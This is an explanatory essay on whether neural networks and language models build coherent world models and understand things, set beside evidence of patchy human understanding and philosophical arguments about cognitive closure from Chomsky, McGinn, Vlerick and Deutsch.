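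The same study suggests why a network might not learn a full model. When Vafa and colleagues retrained an Othello network to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Its original task had required only enough of the board to find the legal moves. Similarly, predicting an orbit doesn't require the concept of force. Kepler predicted orbits without it, and most people would say he understood something about the planets.

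*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any other two. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, a simple probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Because the network couldn't measure distance accurately, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

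Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to its training data so that it would learn to handle small errors. When the network was given a long stretch of an orbit, it learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. It developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's approach, only when they limited its input to the last few positions, which left it no curve to fit. Two positions are enough for Newton's approach because the gap between them gives the planet's velocity and the latest one gives its distance from the sun.

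So this type of network can represent Newton's law, and the earlier failure doesn't show a general limit. The researchers deserve part of the credit, since they knew that Newton's law needs only the recent past. But their help was much less specific than the ellipse that Freeborn built into his model of Mars. Surprisingly, the network got closer to the physics when it had less information.

### Concepts that a model can define but not use

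Teachers often check that a student understands a concept by asking for a definition or a few examples. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call these keystone questions and report that language models can answer them correctly without grasping the concept. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A model would show Potemkin understanding if it correctly explained that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, and then wrote one with lines of six, eight and four.

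An examiner can safely infer what a person understands from a few questions because people's mistakes follow a familiar pattern. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognise one. If a model's mistakes follow a different pattern, its answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding, and a benchmark designed for people may overstate what the model understands. Hills's list of abilities has the same problem if an examiner tests only the items about giving explanations.

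It is less clear that a model that misapplies a concept doesn't understand it. A language model receives text as tokens, which don't line up with syllables, so it might understand what a haiku is and still miscount. Students also recite definitions they can't apply, and we usually say they understand a little. The failure is the strongest evidence of missing understanding when the model has shown elsewhere that it has the skills the task requires, for example if it can count syllables correctly when asked to do only that.

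### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz, the philosophers who described the doctor and the diagnostic system, argue that language models have some real understanding and that it comes in three levels. They tie each level to something researchers have found inside a network.

The lowest level is understanding a concept. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Only that bridge produced the strongest responses, so the pattern was more specific than one for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what its physical form was, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the pattern connects many appearances of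 one thing, as a concept does, and that the model uses it.

At the next level, the model connects concepts to represent how the world is. Some connections are fixed during training, such as the one that activates "San Francisco" when the bridge comes up. Others change as the model works, such as those that represent the board in Othello-GPT. The board is a much better example of understanding, because whether a move is legal depends on how several squares are related. The link between the bridge and the city is an isolated fact, which a person could know without understanding anything about either.

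The highest level is understanding a principle. Here the evidence is a network much like the one Freeborn trained to find remainders after division by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it uses several 113-hour clocks, which run at different speeds. Suppose it has to add 55 and 71, which makes 126 and leaves a remainder of 13. On a clock that runs k times as fast as the slowest, a possible answer c gets the score

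cos(2πk(55 + 71 − c) / 113).

The slowest clock hardly separates 13 from 14. A clock 20 times as fast separates those two easily but confuses 13 with 30. Adding the scores solves both problems:

| Possible answer | Slowest clock | Clock 20 times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The real network used five speeds. Nanda and colleagues checked that it relied on them by switching off parts of it at different stages of training. When they left only the clock parts running, they could see the method forming well before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came as the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The network had therefore been changing gradually, though its test scores didn't show it.

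Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that language models usually work this way. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, from memorised text to general rules. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one pathway that estimated the sum at roughly 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But sometimes a poor mechanism outweighs a good one. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, yet the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions".

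Even if researchers showed that the diagnostic system contains a good model of the disease, the doctor would still need to know whether that model or some shortcut produced the answer about her patient.

### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that even if a network has a good world model and uses it, it doesn't follow that the network could build such a model of something else.

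Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can find the shortest way between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. Each then receives reports about a different environment, also with six places, that state whether a passage joins each of the 15 pairs of places. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one. No question about the original six places, however hard, could have revealed this difference.

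A system might also be able to learn a new rule from a full description but not from examples. Wu sets out five such gaps, which come to roughly this:

| What a system has shown | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|
| It recognises something in many forms | It can learn to recognise something new |
| It can apply a map or rule to new cases | It can find the map or rule itself |
| It can learn a rule from a full description | It can work out a rule from examples |
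| It can work out a rule from examples it receives | It can choose which examples to look for |
| It keeps what it has learned for a certain time | It will keep it for longer, or in other conditions |

Othello-GPT belongs in the second row. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng took it as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. Wu accepts this for the Othello board. But the training process built the model of the board, and the finished network only uses it. The experiments don't show that the finished network could work out the rules of another game by watching it played a few times.

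Beckmann and Queloz make a similar distinction between crystallised understanding, which a model acquired in training, and fluid understanding of a principle that it finds on the spot. They point to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of pictures and must infer the rule that turns the first picture in each pair into the second. Wu adds that some successful systems use a language model to propose many programs and separate software to test them. Those systems can work out rules from examples, but this doesn't show that the language model can do so alone.

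Wu's examples prove only that a system can have one of the two abilities without the other. In practice the two may usually occur together, as Wu allows, and if a system had learned hundreds of maps from observation, we would have good reason to expect that it could learn another. The distinction matters most for subjects that nobody understands yet, because no one could give the system a map.

### Whether larger models are more consistent

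Wentworth's doubts about language models depended partly on whether scaling makes them more consistent. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues offers some evidence from puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. A model reads statements such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". If two lists of statements allow the same seating arrangements, the model should accept the same further statements after either list. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues, but it passed this compression test only 21% of the time.

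Three pairs of models from that study allow a rough comparison:

| Models compared | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, from 8 billion to 70 billion adjustable numbers | 18% to 25% | 23% to 57% |
| Qwen 1.5, from 72 billion to 110 billion | 21% to 53% | 56% to 53% |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 33% to 21% | 18% to 56% |

The study's text says that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table gives 53% for the larger Qwen model. Each score has a margin of error of around four percentage points, so Llama's gain on compression may be noise. In each pair, the larger or newer model did clearly better on one test and no better on the other. This is weak evidence that scale helps, and it gives no sign of steady progress towards a single coherent world model.

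Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. This makes it unlikely that the Othello-GPT result was a fluke, though being able to read the board from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will behave consistently, as the championship network showed.

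Liu and colleagues measured how well small networks learned which positions are close together. More data helped, but by less and less once it covered the space well. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each position made almost no difference. The number of intervals mattered much more. In their smaller experiments, each time it doubled, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to do equally well. A developer who only made the network bigger would have seen little improvement and might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't learn the positions.

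In these experiments, the kind of data and how the network received it seem to have mattered at least as much as size. That counts against the view of Wentworth's sceptic, who took slow improvement as a sign of something missing from language models in general, and against the expectation that scaling alone will turn disconnected pieces of knowledge into a coherent world model. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which are several generations beyond GPT-4, so we can't infer from their failure rates how consistent those models are. An inexpensive way to test this would be to repeat the seating puzzles, with more people and more seats, on each new model from a single developer.

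## How much people understand

When a network's directions imply impossible streets, or a language model defines a haiku and then writes a bad one, critics conclude that it doesn't understand. If people make similar mistakes, then either they don't understand or the critics' standard is too high.

### Zips, can openers and bicycles

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding before giving their ratings. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion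 of explanatory depth*.

People were much better at judging whether they knew a country's capital or the plot of a film, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, also report that the original experiments found no illusion for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Presumably people notice at once when they have forgotten a capital, but don't notice that they have never thought about how a zip's teeth lock together until they try to explain it.

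Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the effect again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. It is less clear what the effect means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. Participants may have started by rating how well they could use a zip and ended by rating how well they knew its mechanism. The training should have reduced this confusion, but may not have removed it. A drop in ratings also shows only that people lost confidence, and doesn't measure how much they knew.

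The psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested the knowledge directly. She gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then picked the correct version of each from four pictures. She counted only serious errors, the most common of which was to run the chain round both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. The percentages below are of people who made at least one such error:

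| Group | People | Drawing | Choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle to look at | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

Advising people to think about what the pedals and chain do, and how a rider steers, didn't help. The group given this advice had a higher error rate, which Lawson attributes mainly to its larger share of women, who made more errors in each of the main experiments. Seeing a real bicycle helped a great deal. People may remember so little about bicycles because they can usually look at one.

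These results show that everyday understanding is patchy, but they don't show that it is rare. In the first group, 60% chose all three pictures correctly, which someone guessing would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing. People also had some idea of their own limits. The first group's average rating of their knowledge was 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 after it, and those who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors.

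Almost all of Lawson's participants who rarely or never cycled had once learned to ride. They could use a bicycle without being able to say how it works, which is roughly the reverse of Potemkin understanding. If understanding means knowing how a thing's parts depend on one another, riding a bicycle isn't the relevant ability. A rider needs to know that pushing the pedals moves her forward, but she can ride without knowing that the chain drives the back wheel.

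### Ideas that survive science lessons

Few people study bicycles, but physics students spend years studying force. Suppose a student is asked how high a ball will go if it is thrown straight up at 20 metres per second. Gravity slows the ball by 9.8 metres per second every second, so she correctly calculates that it rises for about two seconds and reaches about 20 metres. She may still believe that the ball rises because the force of the throw stays in it, and that it falls when this force runs out. According to Newton, nothing pushes the ball up after it leaves the hand, and it keeps rising because it was already moving. Her calculation doesn't use the force of the throw, so her mistake doesn't affect the answer.

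Psychologists call her mistaken idea an *impetus* theory. Researchers have documented it in students since the early 1980s, when John Clement found that many engineering students still held it after a course in mechanics. It may also affect memory. *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes an experiment in which people had to recall where moving objects had vanished. They tended to remember the objects as slightly further along, on a path that fits the impetus theory better than Newton's laws.

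To find out what happens to such ideas when people do learn the science, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. For half of the statements, childhood intuition and science give the same answer, as with "The moon revolves around the Earth". For the other half they conflict, as with "The Earth revolves around the sun". The students did worse on the second kind in all ten subjects, including these five:

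| Subject | Correct when intuition and science agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 seconds |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 seconds |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 seconds |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 seconds |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 seconds |

Across all ten subjects, accuracy fell from 84% to 63%, and answers took about a third of a second longer. A fuller version of the study, published in 2012, tested 150 students, according to Scientific American. The researchers concluded that scientific knowledge masks early intuitions rather than replacing them.

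The accuracy figures alone can't support that conclusion. A student who guesses will be right half the time, so the 50% in mechanics may mean many students never learned Newton's physics. The delays are better evidence, because they remained in nine of the ten subjects when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. Some of the statements are also questionable. Shtulman and Valcarcel treat "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame is largely hot gas, so a well-informed student might have a good reason to hesitate.

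Later experiments suggest that the delay is hard to remove. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a lesson that explained the science and refuted common mistakes. Afterwards, the students judged the counterintuitive statements more accurately but no faster. Shtulman and Young also cite brain scans showing that people who answer such questions correctly have more activity in areas linked to detecting errors and holding back responses. People with Alzheimer's disease often go back to the intuitive answers even when they have plenty of time. These findings suggest that the intuitive ideas remain after people learn the science.

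Professional scientists do better than other people, but they show the same pattern. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite a study in which biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at recognising that plants are alive than that animals are. In a 2013 study by Deborah Kelemen and colleagues, physicists working under time pressure tended to accept statements like "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion", as if moss grew for that purpose. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington (2016) compared 104 adults averaging about 20 years old with 48 averaging 65, and found that early intuitions persist for more than four decades after people learn the science. They also reported that year that science professors were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects.

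As Shtulman and Young point out, though, many of these scientists were answering questions outside their specialities. A string theorist has no more reason than anyone else to think about moss. A professor who takes slightly longer to say that a fern is alive still understands ferns, since she gets the answer right and can explain it. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that learning a scientific theory leaves a person with a single model of the subject. People seem to keep their old model and have to suppress it.

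### Divided minds

In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis described a contradiction in his beliefs about Princeton. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks people believe whatever follows from their beliefs. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so Lewis should have believed that the Moon was made of cheese, but he didn't. He proposed that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, each consistent. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and none contained all three beliefs, so he never drew conclusions from the three together. When he finally considered them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly north-east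 to south-west.

Later philosophers have tried to say what divides one fragment from another. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo suggest that people can have information for one task but lack it for another. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but immediately recognise "dreamt" as one. *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek, 2024) treats beliefs as answers to questions and requires a minimally rational person to avoid only blatant contradictions.

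A philosopher can explain any contradiction by adding another fragment, so the idea is more useful if something predicts which fragment a person will use. Another of Shtulman and Young's experiments, with 100 students, provides some evidence that something does. Some students saw scientific images between the statements, such as force diagrams before statements about weight, while others saw everyday images, such as dumbbells. Those who saw the scientific images judged counterintuitive statements more accurately, though again no faster. The images seem to have made the scientific model easier to use without removing the intuitive one.

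### Cherniak's calculation

It might seem that a careful person could avoid all this by checking her beliefs against one another. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how long that could take. The simplest general method is a *truth table*, which lists every possible combination of true and false for a set of claims. Suppose someone believes that Alice or Bob left a window open, that Alice didn't, and that Bob didn't. There are two basic claims here, one about Alice and one about Bob, so the table has four lines:

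| Alice left it open | Bob left it open | Beliefs that come out false |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Alice didn't; Bob didn't |
| True | False | Alice didn't |
| False | True | Bob didn't |
| False | False | Alice or Bob did |

No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. Each further basic claim doubles the table, because it can be true or false alongside every earlier combination. With n independent claims there are 2ⁿ lines. (Independent claims can't contradict each other. The difficulty comes from beliefs that connect them, like "Alice or Bob did it".)

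In Cherniak (1988), *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, an imaginary computer checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. A proton is about 10⁻¹³ centimetres across and light travels about 3 × 10¹⁰ centimetres per second, so each line takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. (The printed figure is nearly ten times too long, but the total number of lines Cherniak derives is right.) At that speed, the full table takes this long:

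| Independent claims | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 millionths of a second |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 49 days |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 140,000 years |
| 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 37 billion years |

Cherniak assumed the universe was 20 billion years old, in which case the computer could have finished checking 137 claims by now, but not 138. On the current estimate of about 13.8 billion years, it could not have finished even 137.

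The same limit applies to brains and computers, and adding hardware barely raises it. A million of these computers working together could check only about 20 more claims than one. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were such a computer, together they could have checked 402 claims since the Big Bang. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind contains three million elements, including about 100,000 entries in its store of general facts.

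However, a truth table is a very inefficient method. A reader can easily see that the travellers' reports conflict by following them round the loop, without listing every possibility. Computer programs that use such shortcuts can often check thousands of claims, although no known method is fast for every set. The limit is stricter for claims that use "all" and "some". As Cherniak notes, Church's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one such claim follows from others.

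Someone can also avoid the problem by starting from one model. If she can describe a single possible situation in which all her beliefs are true, they are consistent, and she doesn't need to check any other line of the table. A map drawn from one clear picture contains no contradictions for the same reason. Cherniak's calculation therefore shows that a mind that picks up beliefs piecemeal, as people do from parents, teachers and the news, can't count on finding every contradiction by brute force afterwards, not that coherence is impossible. Cherniak (1983), an earlier paper on human memory, argues for judging people by a standard of minimal rationality instead of an ideal one.

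### Noticing and repairing contradictions

Understanding may depend on how people respond when they find a contradiction. The sceptic makes this reply in Wentworth's *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*. Lewis, for example, corrected his inconsistent beliefs about Princeton as soon as he put them together.

But people can take a long time to notice that their ideas conflict. One commenter on the post played a strategy game for dozens of hours before realising that two of their assumptions were inconsistent. They had assumed that an extra unit of food was worth about as much as an extra unit of industry, and that a 10% increase in food was worth about as much as a 10% increase in industry. At typical levels, though, a 10% increase was 0.5 units of food or 5 units of industry. Lawson's participants did no better when she told them to think about steering. Another commenter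 argued that comparing one's ideas with each other is a skill people have to learn, which seems right.

Still, the reply suggests a fairer way to compare people with machines. Any large body of beliefs is likely to contain contradictions, so finding one reveals little. Pointing out the contradiction and then asking related questions reveals more. If someone learns that the railway doesn't run north to south, she should also change her mind about which side of it the station is on. A system that apologises and corrects one sentence, but keeps giving directions based on the old belief, hasn't repaired much.

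### Understanding shared among people

Another reply is that we shouldn't expect to find a coherent model in one person's mind. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) accepts that ordinary people's explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists' may not be so different. Science still works, he argues, because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand.

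According to Cherniak, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated around 1970 that journals were publishing 200,000 theorems a year. Ulam thought that probably no living mathematician could understand everything being written. If a coherent model of mathematics existed anywhere, it was in the mathematical community as a whole, including its journals and libraries.

A community can have abilities that none of its members has, such as the ability to build an airliner that no single engineer could fully explain. On an ability-based account, the community therefore understands airliners, but that doesn't give each member the same understanding. Andy, who asked every expert about ulcers but never learned their evidence, understood ulcers less well than Betty. People may not notice this difference in themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people can feel they know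 something because a search engine or an AI system could easily tell them, and predicts that this illusion will grow as such help becomes easier to get.

On a model-based account, it is less clear that a community understands, because its model may be spread across people and documents that nobody has compared. Scientists have ways to expose the gaps. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends formal models and preregistration, which means committing to a plan before seeing the data. Heck doesn't expect these methods to make explanations complete. On this view, completely understanding even one phenomenon would require something like Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every relevant variable and condition.

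If people get credit for their colleagues and libraries, machines should get credit for their databases and proof checkers. A language model working from memory should be compared with a person working from memory, such as one of Lawson's participants drawing a bicycle, not with the whole of science. A model with tools such as internet search should be compared with a person in a well-stocked library.

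### What each standard would admit

If understanding requires a fully coherent model of the world, then nearly everyone fails, probably including the Yale biologists. One could treat full coherence as an ideal that nobody reaches, but such an ideal is useful mainly for measuring how close people come to it, and that makes understanding a matter of degree.

If understanding is a matter of degree, some machines have some of it. The network that finds remainders after division by 113 has some understanding of a very small subject, and Othello-GPT has some understanding of which moves are legal. The network that navigated Manhattan with an impossible map also understood something about the city, but much less than its success on ordinary routes suggested.

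This doesn't mean that machines understand as much as people do. Pointing out that people contradict themselves too is a good answer to someone who demands full coherence, but it doesn't help the doctor with the perplexing patient. She needs to know whether the system's picture of this disease is good enough to support its diagnosis, which doesn't depend on whether most people can draw a bicycle correctly.

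## Whether some things lie beyond human understanding in principle

People can fill most gaps in their understanding. Someone who draws a bicycle wrongly can look at one, and a student who thinks a thrown ball carries a force can learn Newton's laws. But some philosophers think the structure of the human mind prevents people from ever grasping certain truths, a condition they call *cognitive closure*. If they are right, a mind with a different structure might understand things that people never could.

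### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into *problems*, which people could solve, and *mysteries*, which they could not. The mechanism of heredity turned out to be a problem, since people worked it out.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) argues that biology gives us reason to expect limits on human understanding. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he thinks our mental abilities come with limits in the same way. Rats can't learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however long they practise, because they lack the concept. Chomsky calls the problems beyond our own abilities "mysteries-for-humans", which another kind of mind might find simple. He thinks the existence of such limits should be a truism to anyone who accepts modern biology.

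The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued along similar lines. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, breaks the reasoning into steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. Any such structure limits what a mind can think.
3. A mind with such limits can't grasp some significant truths about the world.
4. So people can't grasp some significant truths about the world.

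Vlerick accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because a limit on how people can represent the world needn't be a limit on which parts of it they can represent. People can't perceive a cave through echoes as a bat does, but they can map it. This objection seems right, and it means that biology makes mysteries possible, perhaps even likely, but doesn't guarantee them. Chomsky's own comparison is also incomplete, since people can't grow wings but have learned to fly. He grants that instruments sometimes let people match the navigation of ants and bees. Rats have no such tools to help them with prime numbers.

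### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Chomsky offers no proof that any particular question is a mystery. The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to give one in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, arguing that people can never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that it can't grasp with its ways of forming concepts.

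He illustrates this with a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. But it could never form the concept of a molecule, so it would stay puzzled. A mind can therefore ask a question that it is unable to answer.

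McGinn's argument about consciousness goes roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how it produces consciousness. Otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. People could form a concept of P only by introspection, by perceiving the brain, or by inference from what they perceive.
3. Introspection can't reveal P. It acquaints a person with her pain but not with how the pain depends on her brain.
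4. Perception can't reveal P. The senses present things as having shapes, sizes and positions, and no property of that kind would explain how a brain produces pain.
5. Inference can't reach P either. People form concepts of unobserved things by extending what they observe, as when they thought of molecules as very small objects. To explain physical facts about the brain they need only physical concepts, and those don't explain consciousness.
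6. So people can't form a concept of P.

He also argues that a general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes, and that anyone who understood the theory would know what that experience is like. He concludes that people can't understand such a theory, because they can't know this. At most, his argument shows that people can't understand a theory that covers every creature, which leaves open whether they could explain their own experiences.

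McGinn leaves open whether any possible mind could understand the link between the brain and consciousness, but he denies that more intelligence would be enough. He thinks our descendants won't solve the problem, however large their brains become, if they still form their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. A mind that solved it might have to think about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. If so, a machine that used human concepts and merely thought faster would fail too.

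The fifth step is the weakest. McGinn argues that nobody could discover P by studying the brain alone, but scientists also ask people what they are experiencing. They then have to explain those experiences as well as the physical facts, so his reason for thinking they will never need P no longer applies. He could reply that combining people's reports with brain measurements only reveals correlations, such as activity in one area whenever someone sees yellow. But scientists often begin with a correlation, like the one between a gas's temperature and its pressure, and find the explanation later. McGinn would need another reason to think they can't do so here.

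The fourth step depends largely on a challenge to imagine something visible in the brain that would remove the mystery. Nobody can, but people usually can't imagine an explanation before someone has thought of it.

### Whether a theory has to feel intuitive

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accuse McGinn of conflating two kinds of limit. People are *representationally* closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively. People can intuitively grasp a false theory, such as the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, and they can have a true theory that none of them grasps intuitively.

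The tesseract, a four-dimensional version of the cube, is a simple example of the difference. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and the number doubles again to 16 for a tesseract. Four edges meet at each corner, and each edge joins two corners, so a tesseract has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. This calculation is easy to follow, but probably nobody can picture a tesseract as easily as a cube. Quantum mechanics is a more important example, because physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman said he could safely say that nobody understood it.

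The accusation is only partly fair to McGinn's 1989 argument. He does treat people's bafflement as evidence that no perceptible property could be P, and quantum mechanics shows that a correct theory can be baffling. But he also says that if God gave people the concept of P, they would no longer find the link mysterious. So he concludes that people can't form the concept, not that they would find it strange.

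Vlerick and Boudry draw mostly on McGinn's 1993 book, in which he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". He also conjectures there that people can't solve the problem of consciousness because they understand things only by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, and consciousness doesn't work that way. Vlerick points out that some sciences, such as economics and epidemiology, don't seem to fit this pattern. McGinn would also have to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that no such explanation could work, which would be difficult if consciousness is a mystery.

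Chomsky thinks physics reached a limit of human understanding more than three centuries ago. Galileo and Descartes believed that understanding nature meant seeing it as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, and Newton himself called this idea "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could accept it. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly lowered their goal from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it.

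This was a loss only if understanding requires a picture of parts pushing each other. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out that a Moon with twice the mass, at the same distance, would exert twice the tidal pull. That person knows how the tides depend on the Moon, which is a large part of understanding them. Newton's discomfort also turned out to be reasonable, since gravity does not act instantly across empty space in Einstein's theory, though the theory's curved spacetime is hardly easier to picture.

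### Minds with tools

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, object that arguments that some things are beyond human understanding are usually about a single unaided brain. People also have writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and each other. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reasoned that humans could never understand curved spacetime because they had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds. Human brains have changed little since, but people now have a theory of curved spacetime.

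They conclude that anyone who calls something a mystery must show that no possible combination of tools would ever help. That is too much to ask, because nobody can list the tools people have yet to invent. Optimists also can't prove that some combination will always work. The history of science favours the optimists, but less than it seems to, because it consists largely of questions that people managed to answer. A subject that people couldn't even begin to think about wouldn't appear in the record as a failure.

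Boudry and colleagues also suggest that if science has a limit, it will feel like a swamp instead of a wall. Each advance will take more effort than the last, but progress will not have to stop at any definite point. This seems the most likely kind of limit. It is still a limit, though, because people might run out of time or money long before they reached an answer.

They are more hopeful about intuition than the evidence warrants. They point out that physicists who work with quantum mechanics for years develop a sense of which answers must be wrong, and that a moving Earth once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. But Shtulman and Valcarcel's students still hesitated over counterintuitive facts they had learned, so people may learn to use a theory well without ever finding it intuitive.

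Tools also differ in how much they help a person understand. A notebook helps her compare ideas that she couldn't keep in her head at once, and a graph can show her a relationship that she would have missed in a table. But if an AI system answers her every question about a disease, she may learn no more about how its causes and symptoms are related than Andy learned from his ulcer experts. If we count her and the system as one extended mind, then people can understand whatever their machines understand, but only because we have counted the machines as part of the people.

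### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch has the strongest argument against permanent limits on human understanding. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is a form of computation. A *universal* computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. An adding machine isn't universal, but an old home computer with enough extra storage could run any program that a supercomputer can, only much more slowly. If human brains are universal too, they can think anything that an artificial mind can. The two would differ only in speed and memory, which Deutsch thinks technology can equalise.

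In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he bases this on physics. He argues that a computer can in principle imitate, to any level of detail, everything the laws of physics require an object to do. That would include anything a possible brain does.

Even if Deutsch is right about computation, being able to run every program isn't the same as being able to understand everything. Suppose an artificial mind understands a subject that no person does. Given enough time and paper, a woman with a pencil could work through its program one step at a time. Doing so wouldn't necessarily make her understand the subject, just as following rules doesn't make the man in Searle's Chinese Room understand Chinese. Even if the systems reply is right, the understanding would belong to a system that she was only part of.

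She would also need the program. The old home computer can run an excellent chess program, but it can't play chess until somebody gives it one. Deutsch recognises this, and he thinks that understanding comes from guessing and criticising explanations, and that every thinking being has to create knowledge in fundamentally this way. His conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that guessing and criticism can eventually reach any explanation, and the universality of computers doesn't establish that claim.

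Chomsky replies that a process can go on forever and still leave things out. The whole numbers, for example, never end, but they don't include one half. He also notes that English allows infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek. The language example seems to help Deutsch more than Chomsky, because an English speaker can learn Greek or read a translation. But Deutsch hasn't shown that every possible theory can be translated into thoughts that people can have, as his argument requires.

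He also argues that a world only superhumans could explain would be no better than a world of magic, in which case people might as well have kept the myth of Persephone. This confuses things that have no explanation with things that people can't understand. Rats can't understand prime numbers, for example, even though there is nothing magical about primes.

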